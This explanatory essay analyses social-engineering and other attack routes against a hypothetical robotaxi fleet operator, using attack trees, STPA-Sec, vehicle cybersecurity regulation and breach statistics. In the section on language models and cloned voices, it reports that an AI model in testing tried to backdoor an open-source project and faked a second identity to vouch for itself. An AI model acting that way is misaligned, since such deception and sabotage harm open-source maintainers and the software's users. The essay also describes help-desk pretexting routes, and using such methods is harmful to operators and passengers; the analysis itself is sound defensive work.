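The two deceptions call for different checks. A phone call to the real company might have exposed the false founder who approached the axios maintainer. Tan had no borrowed identity to check, and a review of Tan's earlier contributions would have found good work. It is also hard to call Collin careless, since many open-source projects survive by giving more responsibility to their most active contributor. The weak point was that one trusted person could publish a package that differed from the public code.

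Developers remain a frequent target. In August 2026 an attacker used a maintainer's account to alter three libraries for the programming language Rust. One of them was present in about 75% of the cloud environments that run Rust applications, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korean Hackers Tied to Rust Supply Chain Attack*. Building a program that used one of the altered libraries was enough to run the malware. Infosecurity Magazine does not report how the attacker got into the account, so this may not have been social engineering. *North Korea's job interview scam runs both ways* (Zorz, 2026) describes a related scheme that targets developers through fake job interviews and also infiltrates companies. Larkline therefore has to consider who might approach its developers and whom it hires.

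### Why people comply

*Social Engineering Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World vs. Cyberspace* (Montañez Rodriguez, Atyabi and Xu, 2022) explains these successes with a psychological model in which people process a message in two ways. They either analyze it slowly or judge it quickly from simple cues, such as a familiar logo or a confident voice. An attack usually succeeds by keeping the target judging quickly, and suspicion moves the target to slower analysis.

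Authority is one such cue. Attackers pose as tax officials or police officers because people cooperate more readily with institutions they respect. Similarity helps attackers gain the trust that members of a group give each other, which was probably the purpose of the other maintainers' profiles on the false Slack workspace. Several studies have found people more susceptible to deceptive messages that fit their own cultural norms. Urgency leaves less time for analysis, though the evidence for its effect is partly indirect. A heavy email load and overwork might make people more susceptible to attacks, and one study found that stress made people more susceptible to scams. The effect of helpfulness is harder to isolate, but two studies found that agreeable people were more susceptible to phishing, which uses deceptive messages to steal information or access.

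Repeated contact can also lead someone to like the attacker and accept a risk for the sake of the relationship, even after noticing the risk.

This evidence is uneven. Montañez Rodriguez and colleagues found that most studies of face-to-face social engineering rely on anecdotes, so they also drew on research on scams. Studies of other personality traits, such as extroversion and neuroticism, disagree on whether they make people more or less susceptible to phishing, so Larkline would have little reason to screen its staff by personality. Real attacks also combine several effects, so we can't tell from an account like the axios maintainer's how much each one contributed.

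### What an attacker could ask of each person at Larkline

The damage depends less on a person's seniority than on what that person can change or unlock.

| Role | What an attacker could induce the person to do | How far the damage could spread |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Install malware, accept harmful code or approve a release | Every car that installs the next update |
| Help desk | Reset a password or register a new phone for logging in | Everything the reset account can reach, possibly the fleet server |
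| Remote assistant | Give a car a wrong answer or reveal information about a passenger | Usually one car for each answer |
| Mechanic | Open the depot, fit an altered part or connect an unknown device | One car, or the whole depot if the device connects to each car in turn |
| Passenger | Leave the car, let someone in or reveal account details | One ride or one account |
| Passer-by | Hold a door open or block a car | One building or a few cars |

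The help desk has an especially awkward job because people call it when they can't prove their identity in the usual way. Suppose someone calls Larkline during an outage, claims to be the engineer in charge of updates and asks for a new password so that the cars can move again. The story combines authority, urgency and a chance for the employee to be helpful. Asking for the engineer's start date offers little protection if the date is on LinkedIn. If the password is reset, an employee who has never written vehicle code has given the caller all of the engineer's access.

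An attacker might deceive a mechanic by posing as a technician from the lidar manufacturer and bringing replacement parts. This would give the attacker physical access to the lidar, which roadside laser attacks are meant not to need, but each altered lidar would affect only one car. A diagnostic computer that the mechanics connect to all 600 cars would be a better target.

Passengers can't change the driving software, but an attacker could trick them into putting themselves in danger. In San Francisco, Waymo's staff advised passengers in a besieged car to stay inside. An attacker who could pose as support might tell passengers in that situation to get out.

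### What a remote assistant can tell a car to do

On 4 February 2026 Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, testified before the US Senate commerce committee. Senator Edward Markey asked where the company's remote assistance staff worked, and Peña said that some were in the Philippines. "They provide guidance. They do not remotely drive the vehicles," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo admits its robotaxis call Filipino ‘response agents’ for help* (2026).

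Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, gave more detail in a letter to Markey on 17 February. Agents respond when a car requests help and do not watch the cars continuously. They might check whether the car is clean or empty, describe something in the street or suggest a path round an obstacle. The exchange usually takes seconds, and in the vast majority of cases the car resolves the problem before an agent answers. The car's software can also reject the advice.

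Waymo's American team that can move a stopped car has a tool for getting it off a fast road and onto the shoulder. An agent prompts the car to move a short distance at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle. By the date of the letter, Waymo had never used this tool outside training. Tesla gives its remote staff more control, letting them drive a car at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. An attacker who deceived a Tesla operator or took over the workstation could do more than one who did the same at Waymo.

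Markey objects most strongly to Waymo's use of staff abroad. In a letter to Waymo the day before the hearing, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) warned that hostile actors might physically take over an overseas centre and gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles". It added that foreign laws might apply to the staff and that distance could delay their advice. At the hearing, Markey spoke of "tremendous cybersecurity vulnerabilities", according to NDTV's *Waymo Reveals Its Driverless Cars Are "Guided" By Remote Workers In Philippines*.

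Waymo replied that no agent anywhere can drive a car remotely and that only staff in the United States handle the most complex tasks. Agents log in with hardware-backed authentication on company devices, may not bring personal electronics onto the operations floor and can use only the tools for which they hold a certificate. Waymo also rejected the argument about distance, putting the median one-way delay at about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. Markey's office correctly answered that the overseas figure is two thirds higher, but the extra tenth of a second matters far less when an agent takes several seconds to answer a question than it would if the agent were steering the car.

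If Waymo's description is accurate, "driver-like control" exaggerates what an intruder in the Philippines could do. But wrong advice can also be dangerous. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the American accident investigator. There was no crash, and five other vehicles also passed the bus.

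Nobody attacked the car in Austin, but the case shows a limit of relying on the software to reject bad advice. If an agent suggests a path through a cyclist, the car can check the path against its sensor data. But the car in Austin had requested help with the question about the bus, so its software had less basis for rejecting the answer. An attacker might exploit this by staging a misleading scene for the cameras, without speaking to an agent. The attack would usually affect only one car, but that car could injure a child.

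The agent was in Novi, Michigan, so a rule that kept all such work in the United States would not have prevented this error. But a single case doesn't show that American and Filipino staff make mistakes equally often. All seven companies that Markey's office questioned refused to say how often their staff intervene, and Waymo called its figures trade secrets. Without those figures, outsiders can't calculate an error rate for either group.

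Markey's concern about foreign law is more persuasive. A government can pressure workers or contractors in its territory, and Waymo's login checks would not stop an authorised agent from giving a wrong answer under duress. Waymo logs every exchange, which should help it find such an agent afterwards. Markey's office said he would introduce legislation on the location and qualifications of remote staff and on connection delays. Such rules should still allow the useful work that remote staff do. The NTSB reports that when a Waymo struck a child in Santa Monica, California, in January, an agent in Novi called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The child had minor injuries.

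### A robot outside a locked door

A robot can also deceive people. In *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) placed a small wheeled robot at the doors of two Harvard student dormitories, where a hidden operator had it ask people to let it through. Residents needed a card to enter, and signs told them not to let others follow them in. A week earlier, all students had received an email warning about thieves who got in this way. The experiment involved 108 people in 72 trials.

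| What the robot asked | People alone who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| To leave the building | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1 of 1 |
| To enter | 3 of 16 (19%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| To enter, disguised as a food delivery robot | 16 of 21 (76%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

The disguised robot carried a box of cookies and the name of an invented company, Robot Grub, and said it was making a delivery. Among people who were alone, the success rate rose from 19% to 76%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Many people who met the plain robot said they could not tell what it was for, while almost everyone who met the disguised one thought it was delivering cookies. This is unusually direct evidence that giving a robot a plausible purpose works, because the robot and the request stayed nearly the same. The exact rates are less certain. The 19% comes from only 16 people, so the true rate could plausibly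 be anywhere from about 4% to 46%.

Groups helped the plain robot more often than individuals did. Booth and colleagues suggest that group members felt reassured by each other's presence and suppressed their doubts. One group asked the robot whether it had a card to open the door. It ignored the question and repeated its request, and they let it in.

People who were alone helped the robot leave about twice as often as they helped it enter, but a sample of 26 is too small to tell whether the difference is real. The data therefore do not support Booth and colleagues' further conclusion that people who were alone were as likely to help the robot enter as to help it leave.

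In 15 trials someone mentioned, either during the encounter or in the interview afterwards, that the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of those they helped it anyway. The apparent link between fearing a bomb and helping may be due to chance, and some people may have thought of a bomb only when the interviewer asked about their concerns. Even so, thinking of the danger did not make people refuse. Booth and colleagues suspect that students assumed someone else would deal with the danger, although no student gave this explanation.

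The experiment tested one type of robot, mostly on students, some of whom let it in because it was new and funny. One helped so that she could post a video. As delivery robots become common, this novelty will wear off, but a robot at the door will also seem more normal. People can also get in this way without a robot. Booth and colleagues cite a test from around 1999 in which undercover American government agents followed airport staff into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. With a robot, however, the attacker does not have to stand at the door and risk being recognised. At Larkline's depot, a mechanic who would question a stranger might hold the door for a robot delivering lunch.

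### Deception by language models and cloned voices

The axios attackers had to copy a founder's likeness, fill a workspace with believable profiles and hold a meeting with several participants. AI can do part of this work. A language model can write messages that fit the target's job and keep up many conversations at once. Voice software can imitate a manager from recordings, so Larkline's help desk could no longer treat a familiar voice as proof of identity.

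AI can make attacks more dangerous by running many at once, even if its messages are no more persuasive than a person's. Suppose each carefully prepared approach has a 2% chance of success. After 35 independent approaches, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98³⁵, or about 51%. One person working through them in turn, at two weeks each, would need 70 weeks, while software handling all 35 at once could finish in two. This calculation leaves out any warnings between targets, so the chance would be lower if developers shared their experiences, as the axios maintainers eventually did.

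A model can also fake support from other people. During a test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 spent 34 hours trying to put a backdoor into an open-source project and, when challenged, used a false second identity to vouch for itself, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026).

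## Tracing one attack across all four surfaces

Suppose the caller who poses as Larkline's update engineer gets a new password from the help desk, logs in to the fleet server and orders 100 cars to stop where they are. The cars accept the order as genuine, and their brakes work as designed. Traffic backs up, an ambulance gets stuck, and a week later the city suspends Larkline's permit.

This attack starts with a person, passes through software and hardware, and does most of its damage in society. Four specialists who each examined one surface could all miss it. The help desk manager might consider a mistaken password reset minor, and the brake engineer would find nothing wrong with the brakes. To plan a defence, Larkline needs to know how each step enables the next, and which of the many possible sequences an attacker is most likely to choose.

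### Attack trees

An attack tree is a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal into the steps that could achieve it, showing which steps are alternatives and which must be combined. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) explains the method with a safe. The goal of opening the safe is at the top, with four alternatives below it: picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting the safe open, or installing it badly so that it is easy to open later. Each alternative can branch again. For example, an attacker could learn the combination by eavesdropping, which requires both that the attacker listen to the owner and that the owner say the combination during that time.

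Analysts estimate the cost of each step at the bottom of the tree and work upwards with two rules:

cost of a choice between alternatives = the smallest of their costs

cost of joint steps = the sum of their costs

The figure that reaches the top is the cost of the cheapest attack. The weakest link is the part of a system that an attacker can use most cheaply to reach a given goal.

In Schneier's example, the cheapest way to open a safe without special equipment is to bribe the person who knows the combination, for $20,000. Paying that person a higher salary might raise the price of a bribe to $80,000. The cheapest attack would then cost $60,000, presumably the price of hiring thugs to threaten the same person, so opening the safe would cost only $40,000 more than before, even though the bribe would cost $60,000 more.

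A human step enters the tree the same way as a technical one. If a fraudulent call to a help desk costs the attacker 2 units and one call in five succeeds, each success costs an average of 2 / 0.2 = 10 units. The average would be higher if failed calls made the staff more suspicious.

The car industry already uses attack trees. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) applies the EVITA and HEAVENS frameworks to a speed-limit function. With both frameworks, it uses trees that show which attack steps are alternatives and which must be combined.

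### The cheapest way to stop Larkline's cars

Suppose the attacker wants to make Larkline's cars stop in moving traffic. The numbers below are in invented units that cover the attacker's equipment, time and risk of getting caught.

Spoofing the sensors of one car costs 8. Stopping 100 cars at once this way costs 800, because each car needs its own device and someone to operate it. Breaking into the fleet server costs 60, however many cars the attacker then stops. Going through the help desk costs 25, because the attacker must both deceive the help desk, which costs 10, and misuse the account to send the order, which costs 15.

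| Route | Surface attacked first | One car | 100 cars | 100 cars, after stronger logins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoof the sensors of each car | Hardware | 8 | 800 | 800 |
| Break into the fleet server | Software | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Deceive the help desk, then misuse the account | People | 10 + 15 = 25 | 10 + 15 = 25 | 70 + 15 = 85 |
| **Cheapest route** | | **Hardware (8)** | **People (25)** | **Software (60)** |

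As the number of targeted cars rises from one to 100, the weakest link shifts from hardware to people. The shift happens at four cars, because spoofing three costs 24, just under the price of the help desk route, and spoofing four costs 32, which is more.

Larkline now requires staff to log in with a physical security key as well as a password, and to collect any replacement key in person. Deceiving the help desk now costs 70, which raises the total cost of that route to 85. Attacking the server has therefore become the cheapest way to stop 100 cars, even though the server is no easier to break into than before.

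The new logins were still worth having, since stopping 100 cars now costs an attacker 60 instead of 25. But Larkline added 60 units to the help desk route, and the cost of the cheapest attack rose by only 35. Raising the help desk step to 45 would have matched the server, and the other 25 units don't make this attack any harder until Larkline also strengthens the server. If it raised the cost of breaking into the server to 100, the help desk would again be the cheapest route, at 85. None of these changes affects the cost of stopping a single car, which is still 8.

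The costs also depend on the attacker. O'Reilly's *An Alternative* notes that its estimates assume an attacker who hires other people for each task, and that time might be a better measure for a skilled intruder who works alone. At Larkline, a resentful engineer with a valid login can skip the help desk and pay only 15 to stop 100 cars, and the stronger logins make no difference. Larkline therefore needs to calculate the tree separately for an outsider, an employee and a supplier with remote access.

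None of the three routes starts with society, but a route to a different goal could. If the attacker wants the city to suspend Larkline's permit, the whole tree for stopping 100 cars becomes one branch of a larger tree, and a fabricated video like the one of the school crossing might be another. If a video convincing enough to sway the city cost 20, society would be the weakest link both before and after the new logins, and spending more on passwords would not help.

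A claim that people are the weakest link at Larkline is therefore incomplete unless it includes the goal, the attacker and the defences already in place.

### Starting from dangerous commands

In System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec), analysts start with the losses an operator wants to prevent, then identify which commands could cause them. *Technical Report* (2022), on automated threat analysis for vehicles, credits the method to Young and Leveson (2013) and describes it as an extension of the safety method STPA.

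Analysts first list the possible losses, such as injuries or a blocked hospital entrance. They then draw a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system and what information each controller gets back. For every command in the diagram, they ask whether it could be dangerous if it were missing, given in the wrong situation, badly timed, or applied for too long or too short a time. Finally, they look for ways each dangerous case could arise, including through an attack.

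Larkline's diagram would run from the city's regulators through managers and staff to the fleet server, the cars and the brakes. One of the commands is "stop", which is dangerous if it fails to reach a car approaching a flooded road or if it reaches 100 cars at once in moving traffic. A stolen password could cause the mass stop, but so could a server intrusion, a faulty update or a tired employee who selects the whole fleet instead of one car. Larkline could address all these causes with one rule: no more than ten cars in a district may receive a stop order within a minute unless a second employee confirms the order. A separate computer would have to enforce the rule, because an intruder on the fleet server could otherwise switch it off.

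This is the method's main advantage over looking for faults in each component. In the opening attack, the danger comes from a valid command sent to too many cars, and no component is faulty. *An STPA-based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis* (2020) similarly distinguishes methods that focus on component failures from those that focus on interactions, and credits STPA-Sec with strengths in analysing social and technical aspects together.

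*Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) describes a comparison by Wei and Madnick, who analysed over-the-air software updates for cars with STPA-Sec and with CHASSIS, another method that covers both safety and security. STPA-Sec identified more hazards, while CHASSIS was more suitable for following information through its life cycle. This single comparison may not generalise to other cases, and a longer list of hazards is not necessarily more useful.

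The main weakness of STPA-Sec is that it can miss the theft of confidential data. An intruder who copies every passenger's travel records sends no dangerous command, so an analyst who focuses on control may overlook the theft. *Data-Flow-Based Extension* reports that other researchers had found such gaps and recommended combining STPA-Sec with threat models that follow the flow of data. A variant called STPA-Priv adds privacy losses to the analysis.

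STPA-Sec also does not calculate which attack is cheapest, so it is little help to Larkline in deciding what to fix first. An attack tree can make that calculation. Larkline could use STPA-Sec to find the dangerous commands and then draw a tree for each one, with "stop 100 cars in traffic" as the attacker's goal. Sidhu similarly combined an extension of STPA-Sec with a modified attack tree method for autonomous mining.

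### Maps that include people

Both methods require somebody to think of the attack or the dangerous command. TREsPASS, a European research project that ran from November 2012 to October 2016, tried to reduce this dependence. TUHH's description of the project, *Technology-supported Risk Estimation by Predictive Assessment of Socio-technical Security*, criticises risk assessment by brainstorming because it can prevent only the attacks that people can think of.

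The project's answer was an "attack navigator", which works rather like a route planner for drivers. Analysts draw a map of the organisation, including its people and technology, and software searches it for routes to the attacker's goal. According to *The attack navigator*, analysts can add a profile of the attacker's skill and resources, so the calculation accounts for the difference between a stranger and a resentful engineer.

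On a map of Larkline, a line would connect the help desk to the engineer's account because help desk staff can reset the password. Other lines would connect the account to the fleet server and the server to the cars. The software could find the help desk route by following these lines, even if nobody at Larkline had thought of it. It might also find that a night cleaner's badge opens the room with the diagnostic computer that mechanics connect to all 600 cars. The facilities manager knows about the badge and the mechanics know about the computer, but perhaps nobody knows about both.

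To rank the routes, the navigator needs estimates for people as well as machines. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, TREsPASS combines technical knowledge of how vulnerable software is with social science on how likely people are to fall for social engineering. That likelihood is hard to measure and can differ between a quiet afternoon and an outage. Staff also have to update the map constantly, because every new employee, door or account can add a route. The University of Twente's *attack navigator for better protection of information systems* presents the results as a complement to existing risk management. This is sensible, because the staff who know about the cleaner's badge still have to add it to the map.

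### Guessed numbers, dependent steps and new routes

The most obvious objection to the Larkline calculation is that its costs are guesses, and adding 10 and 15 does not make either number more accurate. DiLuoffo and Michalson (2021), in *A Survey on Trust Metrics for Autonomous Robotic Systems*, found that no existing set of measures covered a whole system. They also warn that a detailed assessment can look quantitative but remain qualitative if analysts pick features or weights ad hoc.

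A guess can still be good enough for a decision. Before the stronger logins, the help desk was the cheapest route to 100 cars unless deceiving it really cost more than 45, four and a half times the estimate. The exact cost of spoofing matters even less. If the attacker did not need to stop all the cars at once, they could reuse one device costing 6 and spend 2 more on each car. Stopping 100 cars would then cost 206 instead of 800, but spoofing would still be by far the most expensive route.

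Once logins are strengthened, the ranking is less certain. Breaking into the server costs 60 and the help desk route costs 85, so the order would reverse if the server were about 42% harder to break into than Larkline believed. The company would do well to hire a team to try to break into the server before spending heavily on it.

STPA-Sec avoids the problem because it doesn't use costs, but Larkline then has to set its priorities another way. The attack navigator has the same problem, and a large map may need far more estimates than a small tree.

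A second objection is that steps can affect each other. Suppose the attacker wants to stop 100 cars and also lock out the staff who could restart them. Both parts require the engineer's account. If locking out the staff costs 5 once the attacker has the account, the tree gives 10 + 15 = 25 for stopping the cars and 10 + 5 = 15 for locking out the staff, a total of 40. But the attacker has to deceive the help desk only once, so the true cost is 30, and Larkline would think it was safer than it is.

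Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga (2022) treat trees with shared branches as a separate class for this reason. They found that existing calculation methods either suited only particular measures, such as the cheapest attack, or failed on general trees. Larkline can solve a small case by listing every complete set of steps and counting each step once, but the number of sets grows quickly with the size of the tree.

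Dependence can also make an attack harder. If a suspicious help desk employee reports a call, the security team may watch the engineer's account, and misusing it will then cost more than 15. DiLuoffo and Michalson suggest a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows how the probability of each event depends on others. The network can include the warning, but somebody has to estimate how much the warning changes the attacker's chances. They propose limiting how many events can directly influence any one event, which keeps the calculation manageable but could leave out an important connection. STPA-Sec can also include the warning, as information passed from the help desk to the security team, but it does not measure the warning's effect.

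The hardest objection is that attackers invent new routes. Schneier concedes that analysts can always miss an attack, and recommends giving the tree to another person to extend, over several months if necessary. This helps when the second person knows different things. A mechanic, a telephone operator and a programmer would probably add more to Larkline's tree than three programmers.

The attack navigator can find new combinations of the elements on its map, but it cannot find a route through something the map leaves out. If Larkline left its telephone company off the map, the software would not find an attack in which a phone shop employee transfers an engineer's number to an attacker's SIM card.

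STPA-Sec copes best with unknown attack routes, because a limit on stop orders works however the attacker got in. It cannot help with a loss that nobody listed, and an attacker may get around the limit, for example by stopping nine cars at a time on the approaches to a hospital.

*Assured Autonomy* concludes that an argument for a system's safety or security is useful only in its intended context, which includes its assumptions about threats. Larkline should therefore keep a list of assumptions with its tree, such as the assumption that nobody outside the company holds the key that signs updates. When an assumption fails, Larkline then knows which branches to recalculate. Schneier's tree for the email encryption program PGP likewise shows that PGP's security might depend on nobody being able to bribe the programmers.

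### What UN Regulation 155 and ISO/SAE 21434 require

In countries that apply it, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) makes part of this analysis compulsory for vehicle manufacturers. The version in force since 10 January 2025 requires a manufacturer to hold a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its cybersecurity management system. The system must cover a vehicle's development, production and the years afterwards. For each type of vehicle, the manufacturer must carry out an "exhaustive risk assessment" that considers the individual parts and their interactions with each other and with external systems. It must then introduce proportionate protections, test them, monitor vehicles on the road for attacks and report to the approval authority at least once a year.

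The authority has to test a vehicle as well as check documents, so a manufacturer that produced only a written report would not meet the regulation. The authority may test a sample of the protections, alone or with the manufacturer. The regulation does not prescribe attack trees or any other method of analysis.

An annex lists threats that every assessment has to consider. These extend beyond the car's own code to include attacks on back-end servers, false satellite signals, compromised parts and abuse of access by staff. Item 15.1 describes an "innocent victim (e.g. owner, operator or maintenance engineer)" whom an attacker tricks into loading malware or enabling an attack. Item 15.2 covers failure to follow security procedures.

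The annex's measure against deception requires organisations to define user roles and give each person the least access necessary. Larkline could apply this by preventing the help desk from resetting accounts that command cars, which would raise the cost of 10 in the worked example. It could also prevent any single account from stopping 100 cars, which would raise the cost of 15. The annex's measure for procedures requires organisations to ensure that staff follow them and to log security-related actions. Neither measure covers training or measuring how often staff would recognise a deception.

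Some of the technical protections are also incomplete. The annex requires vehicles to guard against false satellite signals by checking that messages are authentic and unaltered, but an attacker could pass this check by recording a genuine signal and replaying it after a delay. Comparing several sources of data, which the annex suggests for manipulated sensor data, would help more. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protecting vehicles from threats to their electrical or electronic components, so it excludes most attacks through society, such as a crowd surrounding a car.

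ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, sets out a process called threat analysis and risk assessment. Engineers identify what needs protection, work out how an attacker could harm it, rate the damage and feasibility of each attack, and decide how to treat each risk. They often rate feasibility by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment an attack would need. These ratings still depend on judgement, but they are easier to discuss than a single invented cost.

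The regulation mentions the standard only in a footnote, as an example of what an approval authority's staff should know. But the Vehicle Certification Agency, Britain's approval authority, states in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that the regulation's requirements map closely to the standard.

The standard also covers incidents after a car goes on sale, but Hamad and Steinhorst observe that engineers do most risk assessment during design. A new kind of attack can make the results inaccurate. They add that the process rates damage by its safety, financial, operational and privacy effects, and tends to give safety too much weight. The regulation partly answers the first criticism by requiring manufacturers to keep their assessments current.

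How engineers model the system also affects which attacks they find. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) presents attack trees for several cars, a drone and a ship's electronic charts. It interprets the standard as requiring every point in a tree to match an element of the system model, such as an electronic control unit or a communication protocol. This keeps vague or irrelevant steps out of the tree, but if the model contains only electronics, it also excludes steps that involve the help desk.

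The regulation has a more serious gap for a company like Larkline. Only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval under it, and they have to manage the risks that come from their suppliers. If Larkline buys its cars, it is a customer rather than a manufacturer or supplier. Britain named fleet operation as a gap in September 2025, according to UNECE's *UN R155* (2025). A British presentation summarised in UNECE's *UN R155* (2026) warned that an automated vehicle could be open to unauthorised requests from an operator under attack, which is what happens when the help desk gives away a password. The presentation proposed that manufacturers identify such risks and tell operators the minimum security that manufacturers expect for workstations that connect to the vehicles.

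The gap is only partial, because a manufacturer already has to consider external systems and back-end servers. But the regulation does not define how the manufacturer should manage risks inside a customer's organisation. The working group responsible concluded in its June session that the British proposal needed further development, according to UNECE's *CS/OTA Task Force* (2026). The UNECE minutes for September record that the group did not discuss the proposal, but invited members to consider a general revision of the annex. GlobalAutoRegs' (2026) list of the group's papers up to 20 November contains no newer proposal on operators.

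A separate UN regulation on automated driving is close to adoption. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object within six months of 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026). Officials expect it to take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*. According to the British presentation, the new rules allow operators to offer automated services and permit someone to end automated driving remotely. An attacker with an operator's login might misuse that power. Unless the annex changes, the security of a help desk like Larkline's will depend mainly on national law, the manufacturer's contract and Larkline's own judgement.

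## Are people the weakest link?

Larkline's weakest link was hardware, people or software, depending on how many cars the attacker wanted to stop and how staff logged in. Security experts often say that people are the weakest link without specifying the attacker or the attacker's goal, and they often support the claim with statistics on past breaches.

### Where the claim comes from

The claim that people are the weakest link in security became common around 2000. In March of that year Kevin Mitnick, a hacker recently released from prison, told a US Senate committee that companies were wasting millions on firewalls and encryption because these did not address the weakest link, the people who use and run computer systems. Schneier wrote in *Secrets and Lies*, published the same year, that people are often the weakest link.

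Later writers tend to drop the "often". Rogers, Crompton and colleagues (2023), in *Detection and Amelioration of Social Engineering Vulnerability in Contingency Table Data*, call it a general observation that "humans are the weakest link in any security system". Their examples include an employee who lets a stranger with a heavy load through a secure door, either to be helpful or to avoid an awkward scene. This shows that people can be a weak link, but showing that they are the weakest would require comparing this way of getting in with the others.

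A better argument for the claim is that people are harder to secure than software. A company can fix a software flaw once and send the repair to every machine, but it has to train each employee separately and train a replacement when someone leaves. People also need some discretion to do their jobs. A help desk has to be able to restore a locked-out engineer's access, for example, so an attacker can always ask for something that a real engineer might need. On this view, deceiving someone is usually easier than any attack that avoids people, and the difference grows as software improves.

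If that were true, attackers who can choose their route should mostly start with people.

### What the newest figures count

The American telecoms company Verizon publishes a yearly study of security incidents, using cases from almost a hundred organisations. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. It defines a breach as an incident with confirmed disclosure of data to an unauthorised party. Several of its figures concern people, and they measure different things:

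| Measure | Share | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Human element | 62% of breaches | Any unintentional human contribution |
| Social actions | 21% of breaches | Deception, manipulation or intimidation at some point in the breach |
| Social Engineering pattern | 16% of breaches | Breaches that mainly follow the typical course of a deception |
| Phishing as the first way in | 16% of breaches, leaving out errors and insider misuse | A deceptive message that needs no conversation |
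| Pretexting as the first way in | 6%, on the same basis | An invented story told in a live exchange, often by phone |
| Stolen or guessed logins as the first way in | 13%, on the same basis | Use of someone's login details |
| Exploited vulnerability as the first way in | 31%, on the same basis | An attack on a software flaw |

People look like the dominant factor only in the 62% figure. Attackers first got in through phishing or pretexting in 22% of these breaches and through software flaws in 31%, up from 20% a year earlier.

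Much of the gap between 62% and 21% comes from stolen passwords and mistakes. DomainTools reproduces Verizon's breakdown for the previous year, when the human element accounted for 60%. Credential abuse came first at 32%, followed by social actions at 23%, errors at 14% and interaction with malware at 7%. The categories overlap. For example, an attacker may obtain a password by phishing and then use it.

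Verizon notes that it is often unknown how attackers obtained a password. It may have come from phishing, malware that collects logins, or an earlier breach. If it leaked from another company's server, the employee's only mistake may have been reusing it. Many errors involve no attacker, such as a letter or file that goes to the wrong recipient. These cases matter for privacy, but they don't show which route would be easiest for an attacker.

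Reports of the figure often omit these distinctions. Security Magazine's *Verizon 2024 Data Breach Report shows the risk of the human element* (2024) describes that year's 68% as insider errors or people falling for social engineering. Security Boulevard's *the humanity of data breaches* (2025) goes further and cites the breadth of human involvement as a reason people are considered the weakest link.

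The claim that people are the weakest link can become impossible to refute if human error is defined broadly enough. *Out to Explore the Cybersecurity Planet* quotes a 2014 IBM report that found human error to be a contributing factor in over 95% of the incidents it investigated. Programmers write the flaws in software, and administrators are often slow to fix them. If their mistakes count too, almost every successful attack involves human failure, and the figure doesn't help anyone choose between training help desk staff and fixing the server.

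The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA (2026), also counts incidents in which nobody obtained any data. It analysed 8,257 incidents from 2025, mostly from open sources, according to Help Net Security's *Europe’s technology backbone is becoming a cyber target* (2026). Of these, 51.3% were denial-of-service attacks, which do not require deceiving anyone, and 39.5% involved unauthorised access.

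DCOD's *ENISA Threat Landscape 2026* (2026), a French summary, reports that phishing made up nearly 78% of social engineering, but this figure doesn't show how common phishing was among all attacks. The same summary attributes six in ten compromises in documented intrusions to exploited vulnerabilities. A year earlier, ENISA's *EU consistently targeted by diverse yet convergent threat groups* attributed about 60% of initial intrusions to phishing and 21.3% to vulnerabilities. That phishing figure includes fraudulent phone calls and malicious advertising. Attackers may have changed their methods, but such a large shift in one year probably also reflects differences in which cases ENISA counted and how it classified them.

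The recent figures therefore count against the prediction that attackers mostly start with people. They also weaken the argument that software is easier to fix. Verizon reports that in 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on an American government list of flaws that attackers were known to be using, and that the median fix took 43 days.

### Why a share of breaches cannot identify the weakest link

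These shares can't settle the question for either side, because they cover mainly attacks that worked. According to an appendix to Verizon's report, its data leave out failed attacks, blocked attacks and undetected breaches. In the *Threat Landscape Report 2025* from CERT-EU, the team that protects the EU's own institutions, targeted phishing by email made up 31% of attempts to gain access in 2025, but seven of the year's nine significant incidents began with an exploited vulnerability. Nine incidents are too few for a reliable percentage, but they show that the method attackers try most often need not be the most common cause of significant incidents.

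Suppose companies like Larkline face 10,000 deceptive messages and 40 serious attacks on their servers in a year, and six of the messages and four of the server attacks lead to a break-in. Attacks on people then account for 60% of the break-ins, although a server attack is about 170 times as likely to succeed as a message. Even a complete count of attempts and successes would leave out the attacker's costs.

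If each server attack costs 5 units and 4 of 40 succeed, each success costs an average of 40 × 5 / 4 = 50 units. If each message costs 0.01 units, each success by message costs an average of about 17 units, and people are the weakest link. If each message takes some research and costs 0.1 units, each success costs about 167 units, and the server is the weakest link, even though the 60% figure is the same in both cases.

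Attackers' choices provide some evidence about which routes are easiest, since criminals have little reason to prefer a harder one. But ransomware appeared in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's data, and many ransomware gangs will take any victim who might pay. A gang that scans the internet for one unrepaired flaw will find it somewhere, so the flaw is an easy way into some company, but not necessarily into Larkline, which may have repaired it. Someone who wants to stop Larkline's cars in particular has to use whatever weaknesses Larkline has.

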